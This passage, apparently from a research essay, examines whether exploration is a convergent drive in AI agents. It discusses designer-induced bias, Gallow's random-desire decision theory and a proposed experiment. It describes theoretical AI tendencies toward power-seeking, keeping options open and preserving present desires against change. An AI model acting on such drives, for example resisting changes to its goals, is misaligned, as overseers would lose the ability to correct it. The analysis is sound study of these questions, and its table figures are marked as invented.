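where r_goal is the reward for reaching the goal, b is a bonus for something new or surprising, and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is large enough, the agent explores because its designer rewards exploring, and it would do so even if its goals gave it no reason to. A goal sampler that favours rarely visited places has a similar effect without a bonus in the formula. A hundred such agents with a hundred different goals may all explore, and their agreement is evidence about the bonus or the sampler.

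If β is zero and the sampler doesn't favour new places, an agent may still explore because exploring led it to its goals more often in the past. Exploring of this kind supports a convergent drive. The curious game-playing agents studied by Burda and colleagues explored for a bonus. The last three generations of XLand agents are better evidence because they kept exploring under the ordinary reward, although earlier generations had learned under a reward that encouraged it. The single-goal agent studied by Bastankhah and colleagues had no explicit bonus, but it explored before it had ever reached its goal, so it can't have learned from success that exploring helps.

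One way to separate the causes is to give an agent the information that exploring would have revealed, for instance by replacing closed boxes with glass ones. An agent that opened boxes to find out what was inside will no longer need to, while one that gets a bonus for opening new boxes will keep opening them. The agents would need some further training with the glass boxes before the comparison, because a habit can persist after it stops being useful, as it did with the keys.

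### Why the hidden prior might defeat the inference

A thousand arms with a thousand different targets for a ball look like a large sample of goals, but they sample only one goal space. Suppose researchers draw k goal spaces at random and n goals from each, and measure how much an agent explores for each goal. The variance of the average is then

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kn),

where σ_b is the spread between goal spaces and σ_w is the spread among goals within one space. As an invented example, let both spreads be 0.3. With one goal space and 1,000 goals, the standard error is 0.30, and nearly all of it comes from the choice of goal space. With ten goal spaces and ten goals from each, it is about 0.10, from a tenth as many runs. Extra ball targets can't make up for having only one goal space.

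Even this calculation overstates the evidence from existing experiments, because researchers choose goal spaces in which an agent has something to learn rather than drawing them at random. Goals such as "stay where you are" or "use as little energy as possible" rarely appear, and filters like those in XLand and in Pappalardo's system remove many of the easy goals that could count against a drive to explore.

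Goals like these are far from rare if one counts all possible goals. Of the 4.3 billion sets of states that could count as success on the table with 16 squares and a cup, exactly half include the state the table starts in, so for half of all goals the arm succeeds by keeping still. Most of the remaining goals are easy too, because each new state the arm reaches has an even chance of being in the set. Only one goal in 64, or about 1.6%, leaves the arm unsuccessful in its starting state and in the first five new states it reaches. If "almost all goals" means almost all of these sets, then almost all goals give the arm little reason to explore widely. (Graded rewards change the picture, because a better state may always be somewhere else.)

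The choice of world also favours exploration. In most of these worlds mistakes do little harm, and some, like Eko's island, hide something worth finding. Exploring is a sensible response to such a world, so it is poor evidence of how an agent would behave in one where mistakes can't be undone.

### Why it might survive

The best evidence for the inference is that similar behaviour appears under very different designs. XLand agents looked for other players whatever their goals, and the Claude agents on the island tried a wide range of activities even without the file that called them curious. These systems share no goal space or learning algorithm. A bias in one feature map can't explain both results, so a critic has to argue that separate teams introduced similar biases. That may well be true, since both teams built worlds that were safe to explore, but the critic needs evidence for this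 too.

Theoretical arguments that do not depend on the sample also give a reason to expect the pattern. Information often improves decisions, and the power-seeking theorems give a related reason to expect agents to keep options open when rewards are assigned to outcomes. Bostrom adds that even goals that seem easy to satisfy may leave an agent with something to find out. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep checking that it had counted correctly and that each one met the specification. By the same reasoning, an arm whose goal is to keep a cup unbroken has a reason to learn what might knock the cup over. But Bostrom's example assumes that checking has no relevant downside, whereas the arm might bump the cup while looking.

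Exploration also does not recur consistently across agents. Two of the papers on language-model agents described earlier, *Look Before You Leap* and *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, report that agents explored little by default, even though exploring would have helped them.

Another reply is that future systems will not draw their goals from billions of arbitrary sets of states. *What goals will AIs have?* assumes that a hypothetical future system, Agent-3, is trained with vast amounts of reinforcement learning on diverse and challenging tasks, some short and some long. People, or programs that people write, will choose those tasks. If exploring helps with most of them, the resulting systems may well acquire the habit of exploring, even though it is useless for goals nobody trains. Ngo and colleagues similarly use "general" to mean general over tasks relevant to the real world,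 because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out generality over all possible tasks.

This is a good reply, but it only supports the claim that exploring helps with most goals of the kind people train on, not the disputed claim that it helps with almost any goal. The narrower claim doesn't cover agents whose goals come from somewhere else. It is also compatible with the drive weakening if people change the tasks, for example by adding many in which exploring hurts performance. Omohundro's "any design" suggests a drive that depends much less on the choice of training.

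Even with this reply, the present experiments don't fully support the narrower claim. Designers choose the goals in both cases, but the positions of a ball on a table and the tasks of a future software agent are different distributions, and someone still has to show that results from one carry over to the other. Training on human-chosen tasks also need not favour convergent drives over other goals. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists "proxies and/or instrumentally convergent goals" as only one hypothesis about what such training would produce, and notes that the goals developers intended would also be decent proxies for reward.

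### Random desires

The wider claim needs a test that doesn't begin with a designer's list. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, attempts one using decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. A function D gives each world W, meaning a way that everything could turn out, a number for how well it satisfies her desires. The expected utility of an act A is

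EU(A) = Σ_W D(W) · P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that she does A. Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow draws D at random, so that no world has a higher expected value than any other, values are symmetric around that average, and the value of one world says nothing about the value of another. In his weak sense, an act is convergent if Sia picks it from a menu of n acts with a probability above 1/n.

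He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but that he is not likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, information can be useful to an agent without giving it a drive to explore.

Gallow finds three biases:

- **Less left to chance.** An act with many possible outcomes has an expected utility that averages many random numbers. Such averages are seldom extreme, so the act is seldom the best on the menu (or the worst). Gallow proves this for desires drawn from a normal distribution.
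- **Keeping present desires.** In a simple example, Sia can choose between two prizes with her current desires, or change her desires and be sure of taking the first prize. Keeping them gives her the better of two random values instead of one. If all the values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.
- **More choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others, and all ten values come from the same distribution. Today's prize is the best only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten.

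He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, and concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false". To show that keeping options open differs from staying alive, he describes a game in which the safe option ends the game, while an agent that plays Russian roulette and survives gets another choice. When the agent, Sia, has random desires, it leans towards roulette.

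Two of these biases have opposite effects on exploring. Opening an unfamiliar door often leads to further choices, which favours opening it, but it may also leave more to chance, which counts against opening it. Gallow's results don't determine which effect is larger in general.

He does describe a case in which Sia, who wants only paperclips, gives some up to avoid information. A reliable predictor has studied her program and has already given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one back. If she learns what it predicted, she will have no reason to hand one back, so it will have predicted this and given her nothing. By giving up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, she can expect to finish with 9 instead of none. The calculation assumes a particular theory of rational choice, an agent that can't commit itself in advance, and a predictor that can read the agent's program.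 Bostrom had already noted that his formula for the value of information assumes that agents are not transparent to others. The example shows that exceptions exist, but they are unlikely to arise for a robot arm pushing a ball.

Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second, and the result extends to whole plans if she can stick to a plan. This is compatible with convergence, because claims about convergent drives concern first steps, which many plans can share. In the two-room world with 8 open cells and 24 locked ones, if Sia cares only about where she ends up, she is equally likely to prefer a given plan that ends in a locked cell or a given plan that ends in an open one. But there is a 75% chance that her best plan begins with taking the key, because three quarters of the plans do. Gallow's bias towards more choices covers such first steps.

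The 75% depends on drawing each cell's value independently. If Sia values all the open cells alike and all the locked cells alike, there are only two values to compare, and she wants the key half the time. Ordinary goals are often like this, since few of them assign unrelated values to nearly identical outcomes. So "random desires" are also a prior, although Gallow states his. He leaves the choice of situation open, writing that he knows of "no natural way to parameterise the space of all possible decisions", so a theorist who wants a number for a particular drive still has to choose the situation by hand.

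Gallow's agent, unlike most autotelic agents, can also have desires about which act she performs. She might dislike opening doors, for example. A ball-pushing arm's goals depend only on φ(s), which records where the ball is but not how it got there. Gallow observes that many formal studies of convergence restrict goals in a similar way. This restriction excludes every goal for which exploring is bad in itself.

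*Instrumental Divergence* accepts a bias towards keeping one's desires, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of two existing kinds of account supports the dangerous version. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Gallow and are more cautious, writing that the exact force of convergence arguments "remains under investigation". They add that showing a drive exists does not show how strong it is, since a state can seek power without wanting it enough to destroy every competitor.

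This leaves open the narrower claim about trained systems. Gallow thinks it is fair to worry that training Sia for a task would make her more likely to want to perform it, but he sets that worry aside and grants that her desires are random. He ends by calling for empirical work on which desires future systems are likely to have.

### Crossing goal spaces with worlds

An experiment could test how far exploring depends on the designer's choices by combining several goal spaces with several worlds and training agents in every combination. Suppose each world contains ten closed boxes whose contents change at every attempt, so that there is always something to find out. Five goal spaces might be positions of a ball hidden in one of the boxes, combinations of objects, a cup that must stay whole, random sets drawn from the full list of states, and goals learned from camera images. Four worlds might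 be the following:

1. Opening a box is free, and everything resets afterwards.
2. Opening a box uses energy that the agent needs for its goal.
3. Opening a box can cause damage that lasts into later attempts.
4. The boxes are glass, so opening them reveals nothing.

This gives 20 combinations, or cells, and ten training runs in each would make 200. Exploring helps the agent in some cells, and in others it hurts or serves no purpose. The learning algorithm, the amount of practice and the random movement at the start should be the same throughout, with no exploration bonus and no sampler that favours new places. Researchers could add a second set of runs with a bonus, to see how agents behave when exploring is itself rewarded, but they should report those separately.

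They should also choose the measure of exploration before training begins, such as the share of boxes an agent opens in its first 200 steps. Otherwise they could pick whichever measure made the agents look most alike. They need to report how often the agents reach their goals too, because an agent that fails to explore may simply be incompetent. The robot with goals only about the ball never learned to use the joystick, although all its goals required it.

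The following numbers are invented. They show why a report has to include every cell and not only the average.

| Goal space (in the world with free opening) | Exploration rate, result A | Exploration rate, result B |
|---|---|---|
| Ball positions | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Combinations of objects | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Cup stays whole | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The means are equal, but only result A suggests a drive that is independent of the goal space. Result B suggests that agents explore when their goals give them a reason to. Its mean also depends on how much weight each goal space gets. If we assume that 80% of goals resemble keeping the cup whole and 10% resemble each of the others, the mean for result B falls to 0.25, while the mean for result A stays at 0.6. Interpreting a flat result like A therefore doesn't require deciding which goals are typical, at least among the goal spaces in the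 experiment.

Result A would still need an explanation, because a hidden bonus or a lot of random movement could also produce it. If agents open just as many boxes when the boxes are glass, they are not doing it to learn what is inside. If they leave the glass boxes shut but open the opaque ones under every goal space, information-seeking becomes a much more plausible explanation. Result B is compatible with Bostrom's thesis as he qualifies it, if most goals resemble the first two rows. The original dispute is about whether they do, and counting rows that the experimenters chose can't settle it.

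Researchers could choose goal spaces and worlds more fairly by having someone who expects a general drive pick half of them before any training, and someone who doubts it pick the other half. For agents built from language models, the model would have to be a third factor, since Claude, GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents behaved so differently on the same island.
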